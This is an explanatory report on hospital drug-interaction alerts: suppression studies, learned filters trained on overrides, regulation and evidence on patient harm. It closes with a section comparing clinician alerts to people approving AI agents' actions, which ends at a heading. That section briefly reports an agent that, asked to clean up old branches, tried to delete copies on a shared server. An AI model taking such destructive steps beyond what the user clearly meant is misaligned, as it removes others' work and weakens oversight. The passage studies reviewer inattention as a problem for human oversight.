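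The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after it. Many orders had set off several alerts on one screen, so they could not tell which alert had led the doctor to cancel. They therefore analysed orders with a single alert separately.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders with at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
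| Share of those orders cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Single interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Single interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Single allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Single duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors accepted 223 fewer of them. Across all alerts, the number of cancelled orders fell from roughly 3,300 to 2,900. The percentages rose because there were fewer alerts.

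Doctors may not have changed their behaviour. If 4,461 of the earlier interaction alerts were severe and doctors accepted 3.9% of them, as they did later, those alerts would account for 175 of the 398 acceptances. The other 223 would come from 14,756 intermediate alerts, an acceptance rate of 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the overall acceptance rate from 2.1% to 3.9% without any change in how doctors responded to severe ones. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they couldn't separate the two severity levels in the earlier data.

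The hospital had also hoped that fewer interaction alerts would make doctors pay more attention to other warnings. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts didn't change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. This counts against the idea that the number of alerts was the main problem. However, 16% of orders still set off an alert after the change, and five months may be too short for doctors to regain trust in alerts.

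The study didn't measure harm to patients. It also couldn't show whether doctors re-entered the orders they cancelled, whether the 223 lost acceptances had been good decisions, or whether the intermediate alerts had prompted blood tests in patients who stayed on both drugs.

### Estimating the harm from suppression

A hospital can estimate how much harm suppression will cause with three numbers:

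expected harm = alerts removed × chance of harm × chance that the doctor would have heeded the alert

An alert can prevent harm only if the two drugs can cause harm together and doctors at least sometimes heed the alert.

Bayview removed about 14,756 alerts. The hospital has no figure for the chance of harm, but the New South Wales pharmacists and physicians linked 0.48% of potential interactions in hospitals without alerts to probable or certain harm. At that rate, about 71 of the removed alerts would have preceded harm. If doctors would have heeded 1.5% of those 71, the suppression led to about one extra harmful interaction in five months.

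This estimate depends heavily on an assumption that doctors heed dangerous alerts no more often than trivial ones. The third number should be the chance that a doctor would have heeded an alert that was about to be followed by harm, which may be much higher than the average:

| Chance of heeding an alert about a harmful interaction | Extra harmful interactions in five months |
|---|---|
| 1.5%, the estimated average for the removed alerts | 1 |
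| 15%, ten times that average | 11 |
| 40%, the average acceptance in the study by Slight and colleagues | 28 |

A doctor who orders a blood test because of an alert should also count as heeding it, which would raise the estimates. But the estimates would fall after accounting for the severe interactions in the New South Wales figure, for which Bayview kept its alerts, and for the harm that replacement drugs can cause.

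The last row implies that the better doctors respond to an alert, the more a hospital loses by turning it off. Bayview could remove thousands of alerts with little loss mainly because its doctors ignored nearly all of them.

### Watching for missed harm

After turning an alert off, a hospital can keep the rule running in the background, where the software records which patients would have triggered the alert without showing it to anyone. Pharmacists can then review a sample of their charts, and the hospital can count warning signs such as high potassium results or the use of drugs given to stop bleeding.

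Counting harmful interactions can reveal a large increase in harm but not a small one. If a hospital expects about 71 in five months, the count will typically vary by eight or so through chance alone. The hospital would probably notice 28 extra cases but might miss 11, and it could not detect a single extra case.

If reviewers find no harm in 300 charts after an alert is turned off, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. They would need about 3,000 charts without harm to rule out a rate above 0.1%. For a rare but fatal interaction, a hospital therefore can't rely on watching for harm after it turns the alert off and has to decide from what is already known about the drugs.

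### A potassium rule, step by step

A filter based on patient data can settle some of the disagreement in Rotterdam. Van der Sijs included one in a set of test cases for Dutch prescribing software. If a patient's potassium is 3.5 mmol/L and the doctor orders captopril (an ACE inhibitor) and spironolactone (a potassium-sparing diuretic), the software should not show an alert, because the potassium level is below 5 mmol/L.

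That rule needs more detail before a hospital can use it safely, because a normal result can soon be out of date. The following version keeps the limit of 5 mmol/L and adds invented time limits, which a hospital would have to set for itself:

| Potassium in the record | What the software does when the doctor orders the second drug |
|---|---|
| 5.0 or higher in the last 3 days | Interrupts and shows the result |
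| Below 5.0 in the last 3 days, with a repeat test booked | Shows nothing |
| Below 5.0 in the last 3 days, with no repeat test booked | Shows a line of text with a button to book one |
| No result, or only one older than 3 days | Interrupts and offers to order a test now |

The rule also has to keep checking lab results after the drug is ordered. Suppose a patient on captopril has a potassium of 4.3 on Monday, and the doctor adds spironolactone on Tuesday with a repeat test booked for Friday. The software shows no alert on Tuesday, but it alerts the doctor on Friday because the result is 5.4. A rule that uses only drug names would have alerted the doctor on Tuesday, when the potassium was normal, and done nothing on Friday.

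Filtering alerts by patient data gives the internists and the surgeons what each group asked for without sorting doctors by specialty. The alert still appears for a surgeon who hasn't measured the patient's potassium, but not for an internist who has just measured it and booked another test.

Missing results are the greatest danger in such a filter, because the way the rule is written can determine whether the alert appears. The rules "show the alert if potassium is 5 or higher" and "hide the alert if potassium is below 5" do the same thing for every patient with a result. But software often treats a comparison with a blank value as false, so for patients with no result, the first rule hides the alert and the second shows it. Before turning the filter on, a hospital should test it on patients with no result, with an old result and with a result from an outside laboratory.

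Even a well-written rule can miss patients at risk. A potassium level of 4.9 is more worrying in someone with failing kidneys than in someone with healthy ones, and a third drug may push it higher. Each extra condition makes the filter more accurate but requires another piece of data that may be missing or out of date.

### A filter in live use in Colorado

Rosenberg (2025), in *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool*, evaluated a patient-data filter that had been running for years at UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado. The filter covers ten drugs that can lengthen the QT interval, including the antibiotic azithromycin and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. A doctor who orders one of them sees an alert only if an earlier ECG showed a corrected QT interval of at least 500 milliseconds. These alerts check a single drug against the patient's ECG rather than against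 a second drug, but hospitals want the same kind of filter for QT interactions.

The data covered 178,097 hospitalisations between 2011 and 2024. The alert appeared in 14,963 of them (8.4%), and doctors removed the order in response to 60% of the alerts, far above the usual rate for interaction alerts. Patients who triggered the alert had 2.28 times the odds of dangerous QT lengthening after the order (95% confidence interval 2.10 to 2.47).

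But the risk of QT lengthening did not change significantly after the hospitals introduced the alerts, and it didn't depend on how doctors responded to them. Deaths were higher afterwards, but probably not because of the alerts, since the comparison spans many years and includes the COVID-19 pandemic. The result for QT lengthening is harder to dismiss. Patients with a very long QT interval are often seriously ill, and removing one drug may not change their risk much. Rosenberg concludes that an alert is justified only if it identifies patients at high risk and doctors can do something effective about that risk.

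### Learning from past overrides

Writing a separate rule for every drug pair would take years. An alternative is to train a machine learning model to predict which alerts doctors will override, and to hide those.

A model trained on thousands of past alerts from the alert log can estimate the probability that a doctor will override a new one. For each past alert, the training data includes the doctor's response and details such as the two drugs, the doctor's specialty, the patient's age and laboratory results, and whether the patient had taken the combination before. The hospital then sets a limit, perhaps 95%, and hides every alert with a higher predicted probability.

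The problem is that an override isn't the same as an irrelevant alert. The share of alerts that doctors override depends on two different things, how many are irrelevant and how many relevant ones doctors miss:

P(override) = P(irrelevant) × P(override if irrelevant) + P(relevant) × P(override if relevant)

A model trained on overrides learns only the total override rate, which combines relevant and irrelevant alerts and can be misleading. In an invented example, 10% of alerts for drug pair A and 50% of alerts for pair B are relevant. Doctors in two hospitals both override 98% of irrelevant alerts. Doctors in the first hospital read the alerts and override only 10% of the relevant ones, while those in the second click from habit and override 95% of them.

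| | Pair A, 10% relevant | Pair B, 50% relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate where doctors read alerts | 89% | 54% |
| Override rate where doctors click from habit | 98% | 97% |

With a limit of 95%, the model hides no alerts in the hospital where doctors read them. In the other hospital, where doctors already miss more warnings, it hides the alerts for both drug pairs, including one that is relevant half the time.

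*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about giving NSAIDs to patients who inherited a slow version of CYP2C9, the enzyme that also breaks down warfarin. Doctors accepted 70% of alerts for patients with the slowest form and 61% for those with the intermediate form. Previous use made a much bigger difference. Doctors accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken an NSAID before and an implied 96% for everyone else.

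A model trained on these responses would rely mostly on previous use of the drug. That may be partly sensible, since a patient who has tolerated a drug is less likely to react badly to the next dose. But a patient's genes don't change, and the risk of stomach bleeding or kidney damage from NSAIDs continues for as long as the patient takes them. The model can't distinguish doctors who considered this from those who just renewed a familiar prescription.

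The log can also record a doctor's response incorrectly. A model trained on the log that Park and colleagues checked would have been given the wrong response for 155 of 382 alerts, because doctors seemed to drop the orders but then re-entered them.

Once the filter is running, its mistakes become harder to correct. Doctors can't respond to hidden alerts, so the model gets no new evidence about them. A hospital could keep showing a small random share of the alerts the model would hide, or have pharmacists review them.

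Pharmacists' judgments, like those from the Leuven reviews, would also make better training data than records of which alerts doctors tend to override. A model could be trained on the reviews to predict which overrides would worry a pharmacist who had looked at the patient. It would also reproduce the pharmacists' mistakes, and it would have only 453 examples of overrides that needed advice.

### What learned filters have achieved so far

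Some machine learning tools already produce alerts in working hospitals, but the strongest results concern prescribing problems other than drug interactions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, a tool that looks for drugs that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. In live use, it produced alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. But doctors could accept an alert by adding the missing diagnosis to the record, without changing the drug. The study also had no control group.

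MedAware, a commercial tool, looks for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the hospital's older rules. MedAware's alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant and caused "over 8 times as many prescribing changes".

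The eightfold increase is almost certainly in prescription changes per alert, not in total changes. The MedGuard study reports that doctors changed prescriptions after 43% of MedAware alerts on an internal medicine ward. If total changes had risen eightfold with 100 times fewer alerts, doctors would have acted on only about one in 1,900 of the old alerts, which is far below any published rate. If the figure is per alert, total changes fell by about 92%. The reduction in alerts may justify that loss, but as at Bayview, a higher acceptance rate can accompany many fewer corrected orders.

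MedAware may partly make up for this by finding problems that ordinary rules miss. At two academic medical centers in Boston, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers checked a random sample of the alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid.

Language models are at an earlier stage. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 300 questions about official contraindications. On its own, the model answered about half correctly. Adding a search step that gave it relevant entries from public drug safety databases raised its accuracy to 89% for drug combinations. A conventional program could answer those questions by looking up the pair in the same data. The test also didn't cover whether a contraindication mattered for a particular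 patient, which a filter has to decide.

Work on allergy alerts has the same gap between testing and use. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads free-text notes about past reactions to judge whether an allergy warning is needed. It was more accurate than conventional rules, but the test used invented patients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, also from 2026, searched existing records for signs that patients had tolerated the drug in question.

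| Tool | What it checks | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| MedGuard | Drugs that don't match a diagnosis | Live use, without a control group |
| MedAware at Sheba | Unusual prescriptions | Live use, compared with older rules |
| MedAware in Boston | Unusual prescriptions | Chart review of a sample of alerts |
| Language model with a search step | Official contraindications | 300 questions |
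| HELIOT | Allergy alerts | Invented patients |

None of these studies tested a learned filter for drug-interaction alerts on live orders, so hospitals can't tell from them how many alerts such a filter could safely hide.

Language models can also rewrite alerts instead of hiding them. *MARD* (2026) proposes training a small model to name an interaction's mechanism, direction and supporting evidence. It argues that the root cause of alert fatigue is the content of alerts rather than their volume, because a vague warning gives the clinician nothing to act on.

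The Rotterdam interviews support only part of this. Respondents cited an alert's text 95 times as a reason to keep the alert, usually because the text recommended a dose change, a test or another drug. But when researchers showed them the complete text, with more about consequences, mechanisms and literature, respondents changed their minds in only 14 of 576 assessments (2.4%). In 63 assessments they complained, unprompted, about the length, content or order of the text. Doctors seem to value advice on what to do more than an explanation of why. At Erlangen, most alerts were correct but didn't apply to the patient, which a clearer description of the mechanism wouldn't fix.

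### Who may turn an alert off

In most hospitals, a committee decides whether to turn alerts off. At Bayview, the medication safety committee asked for fewer alerts, a team that works on medication errors proposed the new threshold, and the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee approved it. The hospital then emailed its clinicians about the change.

Committees also need to check alerts after approving them. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, describe a Mayo Clinic audit that left out drug-interaction alerts, but the method would work for them too. The team counted overrides for about 1,500 interruptive alerts over six months and found that 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. They then asked a panel of more than 30 clinicians, pharmacists and technical staff why each of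 the 11 existed and why people overrode it.

Three of the 11 alerts had risen sharply. One warned that a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection, and the technical staff found no fault in its logic. The increase came around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19, a change in practice that the alert hadn't been updated to reflect. An audit that looked only for programming errors would have missed the cause. The panel also traced four of the other eight alerts to regulatory requirements, which a committee can't ignore just because staff find the alerts annoying.

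Fear of lawsuits can discourage a committee from turning off any alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues warned that uninformed suppression could lead to negligence claims if a patient came to harm that an alert might have prevented. AHRQ PSNet also mentions liability concerns in its summary of the work on the 15 high-priority interactions. If a vendor lists an interaction and leaves the hospital to decide whether to show it, the hospital takes on much of the legal worry.

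Keeping every alert isn't legally safe either, because a log of overridden warnings can become evidence against the doctor. A patient who sues over a missing alert would generally have to show that the alert would have made a difference, which is difficult if doctors had overridden 98% of those alerts. A hospital that turns an alert off is in a better position if it can produce its data, its reasons and a plan for monitoring. These arguments rest on general negligence principles, not on court decisions about suppressed alerts.

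Safety tests can also push hospitals towards more alerts. In such a test, staff enter dangerous orders for invented patients and count how many trigger a warning, so a hospital that turns off alerts may score lower. Van der Sijs's test for Dutch software addresses this with 29 items that should produce an alert and 19 that should not, including the potassium case. In January 2007 she and her colleagues tried it on six systems that used the same national drug database. The results varied widely, and hardly any system could use laboratory results to show or hide an alert.

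US federal rules allow hospitals to suppress interaction alerts. To meet the certification criterion for interaction checks, software must let hospitals adjust which severity levels produce a warning and must restrict who can make that change. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and clinicians need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains.

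In October 2026, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, changed its rules with *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Most changes take effect on December 28, 2026, or January 1, 2027. The criterion for drug-interaction checks should be unchanged, because it doesn't appear in ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, which lists everything the office wanted to remove or revise.

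The new rule matters more for learned filters. Developers of certified software previously had to disclose structured information about their decision support tools, including the data and testing behind any predictive models, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. HTI-5 drops both requirements, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A hospital that buys a model to hide alerts will therefore have to ask for this information in its contract. It should ask in particular whether the developer trained the model on overrides or on reviewed charts.

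The Food and Drug Administration regulates some decision support software as a medical device. US law exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

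An ordinary interaction alert fits the exemption fairly easily, because the doctor can see the two drugs and look up the evidence. It is less clear how the condition applies to a model that hides alerts, since a doctor can't review the basis for a decision she doesn't know the software has made.

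## Whether interaction alerts reduce harm

Turning off an interaction alert endangers patients only if the alert was protecting them. Few researchers have checked whether these alerts do, and most studies instead measure what doctors order. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of research in primary and long-term care, lists only five studies whose main outcome was harm, such as an injury or an unplanned hospital stay.

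An alert might change what doctors prescribe, reduce the number of clinically relevant interactions, or reduce the number of injured patients. Each can happen without the others, though studies often treat them as one benefit. If a doctor cancels iron tablets for a patient who already takes them hours apart from her thyroid hormone, the prescription changes but the patient is no safer. If an alert prompts a doctor to order an INR test for a patient taking warfarin and an antibiotic, the patient may avoid a bleed even though the prescription stays the same.

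Even a large fall in relevant interactions may protect few patients from harm. In the New South Wales hospitals that had no alerts, only 1.8% of relevant interactions led to probable or certain harm.

### Five Australian hospitals

In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues compared those three hospitals with two others that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts switched on. Pharmacists reviewed over 2,000 charts from six months before and six months after each hospital changed systems.

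The team had planned to study six hospitals. Melissa Baysari, who led the research, said in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that they had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed that alerts protected patients.

Across the five hospitals, 75% of patients had a potential interaction and 48% had a clinically relevant one. Of the 37,229 potential interactions, 200 (0.5%) led to harm. Introducing alerts did not significantly change the rate of clinically relevant interactions or harm, and Baysari and colleagues conclude that alerts in their current form don't prevent relevant interactions. They reported these results in a conference abstract without confidence intervals, and they don't seem to have published a full paper.

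A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. In the control hospitals, which had no interaction alerts, harmful interactions fell from 57 before the change to 19 after it. If a hospital had introduced alerts at the same time, it might have attributed the drop to the alerts. Electronic charts may have made it easier for staff to see what a patient was taking. The drop could also be chance, since all 76 harmful interactions occurred in 11 patients.

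Harm occurred in 0.54% of potential interactions across all five hospitals, compared with 0.48% in the control group alone. If the researchers defined harm the same way for both figures, the two hospitals with alerts account for the remaining 124 harmful interactions out of 21,369, or 0.58%. Many of those interactions date from before the alerts existed, so the higher rate doesn't suggest that alerts caused harm. The control group's count would be 128 if it included merely possible harm. If the total of 200 does include possible harm, the count for the hospitals with alerts drops to 72, or 0.34%.

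### Too few injuries to find a benefit

If the 200 harmful interactions clustered as they did in the control hospitals, at about seven per patient, they occurred in only about 30 people, which may be too few to detect a benefit.

A rough calculation shows how many patients the study would have needed. Suppose that 1% of patients come to harm and that alerts halve this to 0.5%. The researchers have to compare four groups, before and after the change at each type of hospital. For an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is:

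n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] ÷ d²

Each *p* is the rate of harm in one group, 0.5% for the alert hospitals after the change and 1% for the other three groups. The difference to detect, *d*, is 0.5 percentage points. The required sample is about 10,900 patients per group, or more than 43,000 charts in total. A calculation based on odds ratios would give a lower total, but still over 30,000. With about 500 patients in each group, the researchers could expect around five injured patients per group, or two or three in the alert hospitals after the change if alerts halved the harm.

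The study's results are therefore consistent with alerts preventing no injuries or preventing half of them. Its result for clinically relevant interactions is more informative, because nearly half of the patients had such an interaction.

Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, provide the missing confidence intervals for part of the data. They studied 1,144 adults at the same five hospitals who received an opioid painkiller and at least one other drug. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found:

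| Outcome | Patients affected | Odds ratio with alerts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any potential opioid interaction | 847 (74.0%) | 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) |
| A clinically relevant opioid interaction | 548 (47.9%) | 1.06 (0.72 to 1.55) |
| Harm from an opioid interaction | 11 (1.0%) | No significant reduction |

The alerts seem to have changed prescribing. If 74% of patients would have had a potential interaction without alerts, an odds ratio of 0.55 means that about 61% had one with them. But there was no sign that relevant interactions fell. For a starting rate of 48%, the confidence interval runs from 40% to 59%, so a modest benefit is still possible, as is an increase.

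Doctors may have stopped prescribing the combinations that were easiest to avoid and continued prescribing those their patients needed. Most of the harmful interactions involved an opioid with another drug that depresses the central nervous system, and a patient in severe pain may need both. Young and colleagues can't confirm this explanation from rates alone. A study that counted only potential interactions would have reported a clear success.

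Some alerts may also fail because the person who sees them did not choose the drug. *Nudging hospitals towards evidence‐based decision support for medication management* (Westbrook and Baysari, 2019) describes two studies at another Australian hospital. On ward rounds, senior doctors chose the drugs while junior doctors typed the orders and saw the alerts. Nearly half of the orders set off an alert, but the junior doctors read fewer than 20% of the alerts and changed no orders. When junior doctors prescribed alone at night, they read nearly 80% of the alerts and changed about 5% of their orders.

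### What the reviews include

Three recent reviews reach conclusions that seem contradictory, mainly because they cover different alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) included only controlled studies of interaction alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) covered all kinds of prescribing alerts and included many studies without a control group. The broadest review, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 2024), mostly summarises other reviews.

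| Review | What it included | Effect on prescribing | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 7 randomised trials and 1 cohort study of interaction alerts, with 43,413 patients | Modest change: odds ratio 2.08 (1.01 to 4.27) | No significant fall in harmful interactions: odds ratio 0.86 (0.56 to 1.34) |
| Bell and colleagues | 69 studies of all prescribing alerts | Better in 58 studies, but in only 5 of 10 that isolated interaction alerts | Better in 7 of the 11 studies that reported it |
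| AHRQ | 27 systematic reviews, 1 overview of reviews and 5 individual studies | Fewer medication errors (moderate-strength evidence) | Fewer adverse drug events (low-strength evidence) |

Holbrook and colleagues searched for research up to the end of 2024 and found only eight studies. Their estimate for harmful interactions is compatible with effects from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase. Like the Australian study, it gives no good evidence of a benefit but doesn't rule out a substantial one.

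In the same study, 0.14% of patients died with alerts and 0.07% without. Deaths were so rare that this difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.94, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 4.29). An alert can hurt someone, as happened when a nearly hard stop delayed treatments in the Philadelphia trial, but these death rates are poor evidence that alerts in general cause harm.

Bell and colleagues are much more positive. They write that better prescribing seems to benefit patients, though they warn readers not to assume this, since 84% of their studies didn't report patient outcomes. Their evidence on interaction alerts is thin. Patients did better in seven studies, but only one of these, a Dutch trial in intensive care, linked interaction alerts alone to a better outcome. Five tested other kinds of alerts, such as dose advice for patients with poor kidney function. The remaining study,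 from 1999, combined several kinds, and its interaction alerts had no effect on prescribing.

The quality of the studies is another problem. Only two of the 13 randomised trials in the review clearly concealed the allocation, so that the people enrolling participants couldn't tell which group the next person would join. Of the 56 before-and-after and time-series studies, 12 allowed for seasonal changes. Counting favourable studies also doesn't show the size of the benefit, and researchers are more likely to publish favourable results.

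Westbrook and Baysari cite an earlier review that had a similar result for interaction alerts. Two of its six studies of these alerts reported improvements in prescribing or patient outcomes, compared with five of its six studies of alerts about conflicts between a drug and a patient's medical condition.

AHRQ's favourable conclusion covers order entry and decision support together. Typed orders can prevent mistakes without any alert, for example by eliminating illegible handwriting, so the fall in errors doesn't show that interaction alerts work. AHRQ also notes that researchers usually measured the benefits and the unintended effects, such as alert fatigue, in different studies and settings, so a hospital can't subtract one from the other to get a net benefit.

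### A modelled benefit in Massachusetts

Because injuries are too rare to count in most studies, Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) used a model to estimate the benefit of alerts. They used 279,476 prescriptions that set off alerts between January and June 2006, written by 2,321 Massachusetts outpatient clinicians. Drug Store News' *Fewer e-prescribing alerts could save lives* (2009) reports that four physicians and three pharmacists assessed a sample of 100 common interaction alerts, estimating how likely an adverse drug event was in each case, how severe it would be and what medical care it would require.

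Clinicians overrode about 91% of interaction alerts, but in the model, the accepted ones prevented an estimated 402 adverse drug events. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 133 to 846. Most of the 402 events were minor, but 49 were potentially serious, and the alerts may have prevented three deaths and 39 hospital stays. On average, it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event.

At 331 alerts per prevented event, 402 prevented events imply about 133,000 alerts. That is fewer than half of the alerted prescriptions, probably because the researchers excluded redundant alerts and allergy alerts, many of which clinicians still had to deal with. Counting all 279,476 alerted prescriptions gives 695 per prevented event.

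The result depends most on the panel's estimates of how often an interaction causes harm. If clinicians accepted 9% of 133,000 alerts, they accepted about 12,000. Preventing 402 events would then mean that about 3.4% of those orders would otherwise have led to harm. This is seven times the 0.48% that reviewers found in the New South Wales hospitals. With the lower rate, the model would give:

1 ÷ (0.09 × 0.0048) ≈ 2,300 alerts per harmful interaction prevented

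The New South Wales rate may be too low for this purpose. Reviewers there followed patients only until they left hospital, but an outpatient may take two interacting drugs for months without a blood test. Clinicians may also have accepted the more dangerous alerts, although in the three-state study from the same period they accepted severe alerts only slightly more often than mild ones. Still, the seven panel members estimated probabilities rather than counting injured patients, and a factor of seven changes the conclusion greatly.

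In the model, an accepted alert also seems to count as preventing all of the expected harm. In practice, a pharmacist might have caught the problem anyway, or the replacement drug might have caused harm of its own. However, counting no benefit from overridden alerts understates the total, because some clinicians who override an alert still respond to it by counselling the patient or changing the monitoring.

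Weingart and colleagues' most useful result may be how unevenly the benefit is spread. About 10% of alerts accounted for 60% of the adverse drug events prevented and 78% of the cost savings. If that 10% refers to the number of alerts shown, and not to the number of different drug pairs, the two groups compare as follows:

| Alerts | Share of alerts | Share of events prevented | Alerts per event prevented |
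|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful | 10% | 60% | 55 |
| All others | 90% | 40% | 745 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 331 |

This comparison is less sensitive to errors in the panel's estimates. If the panel overestimated every risk by the same factor, the true totals would be lower but the shares would be the same.

Weingart and colleagues recommend suppressing the low-value alerts. If clinicians kept accepting 9% of the remaining alerts, this would lose 40% of the modelled benefit. To make up the loss, they would have to accept about 15% (9% ÷ 0.6). Clinicians at Partners accepted far more than 15% of their interruptive alerts, so that target is plausible, but nobody has shown that reducing the number of alerts is enough to reach it.

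### Useless alerts or diluted ones

This evidence could mean that interaction alerts, as hospitals now use them, don't work. The Australian study and the review by Holbrook and colleagues support this interpretation, and Baysari told Australian Pharmacist that she would not recommend turning on interaction alerts without some kind of "smart technology". She also argues that a hospital that keeps adding alerts shifts responsibility to clinicians, who then take the blame for missing an important one.

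The other reading is that a small set of alerts works and the rest make it less effective. Weingart and colleagues' model supports this reading, as do several trials and studies of short lists. According to *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts for pharmacists, Humphries and colleagues introduced alerts for eight critical drug pairs. The rate at which patients received both drugs in a pair fell from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions, a 31% reduction. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions of antimicrobial agents* describes a similar success at one hospital, where the alerts covered only the use of certain antimicrobial drugs together with metals such as iron or magnesium. Neither result shows that fewer patients were harmed.

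The Dutch intensive care trial is the strongest evidence for dilution. Nine units switched, at different times and in random order, to alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders. Five of the nine units already had interaction alerts, so the improvement didn't come only from giving alerts to doctors who had none. Bell and colleagues also list shorter intensive care stays among the trial's results. AHRQ's review fits this pattern. It rates the evidence that improved or targeted decision support reduces adverse drug events as moderate, and the evidence for decision support in general as low.

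Better targeting alone may not reduce harm. About half of the potential opioid interactions in Australia were clinically relevant, a much higher share than among all interactions, but the alerts didn't measurably reduce the relevant ones. In Colorado, doctors dropped the order after 60% of the filtered QT alerts, but there was no detectable fall in dangerous QT lengthening.

The two readings are compatible for the long alert lists that most hospitals use, and both are reasons not to switch on every alert a vendor supplies. They differ on whether a short list is worth keeping. Baysari and colleagues ask whether alerts should focus on interactions at all, given how rarely interactions cause harm, but they also recommend working on a narrow range of alerts that target actual injuries. The evidence that a short list improves prescribing is reasonably good, but the evidence that it reduces injuries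 is very weak.

A trial could settle whether interaction alerts reduce harm by randomly assigning hospitals or wards to a full list of alerts, a short list or none. It would be more practical in high-risk patients. To detect a halving of harm between two groups, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each if 1% normally come to harm, but only about 430 if 10% do. They would need more than this to allow for similarities between patients on the same ward.

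## What the record implies for AI systems that refer decisions to people

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents stop to ask permission before some of these steps. As with a drug-interaction alert, a fixed rule flags a proposed action, a person must decide whether to continue, and continuing is the easiest response.

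The most widely reported example is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, the user has to approve or deny most commands and file changes. Approving a request corresponds to overriding an alert, because both let the action go ahead. Writers on AI oversight, however, use "override" for the opposite case, in which a person stops or reverses the machine's action. Inattention therefore leads to many overrides of drug alerts but few overrides of AI agents.

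### Where the two situations differ

A prescriber has already chosen the drug when the alert appears, so she has to reconsider her own decision. A person reviewing an AI agent's proposal may find it easier to refuse because their own pride isn't involved. But people also tend to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong, which researchers call automation bias. AHRQ describes the same shift from making decisions to reviewing them among clinicians who use AI tools, often with little insight into how the software reached its conclusion.

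The closest medical parallel to a person reviewing an AI agent's requests is probably a junior doctor typing a senior doctor's orders on a ward round. In the Australian research that Westbrook and Baysari describe, junior doctors read far fewer alerts on these rounds than when they prescribed alone, though this evidence comes from a single hospital. If reviewers are similarly inattentive, override rates among ordinary prescribers are too optimistic a guide to how carefully they will review requests.

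People who review an AI system's requests may also know less about what they are approving than doctors do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A doctor who sees an alert about warfarin and an antibiotic knows both drugs and can look up the patient's INR.

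Prescribers are professionally liable for their orders. A developer who runs an agent on her own computer also has something to lose, but an employee who clears a queue of requests for other people's projects may lack the context to judge them and have no responsibility for the results.

AI systems can also refer decisions to people much more often. Anthropic estimates that its prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, while the average admission in the New South Wales hospitals had 13 potential interactions over the whole stay.

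Finally, the right answer may be harder to establish for an agent's action than for a drug alert. A pharmacist can check an override against blood tests and guidelines, but the right action for an agent often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The user may have wanted that, or only to delete the copies on their own machine.

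### How often people approve an agent's requests

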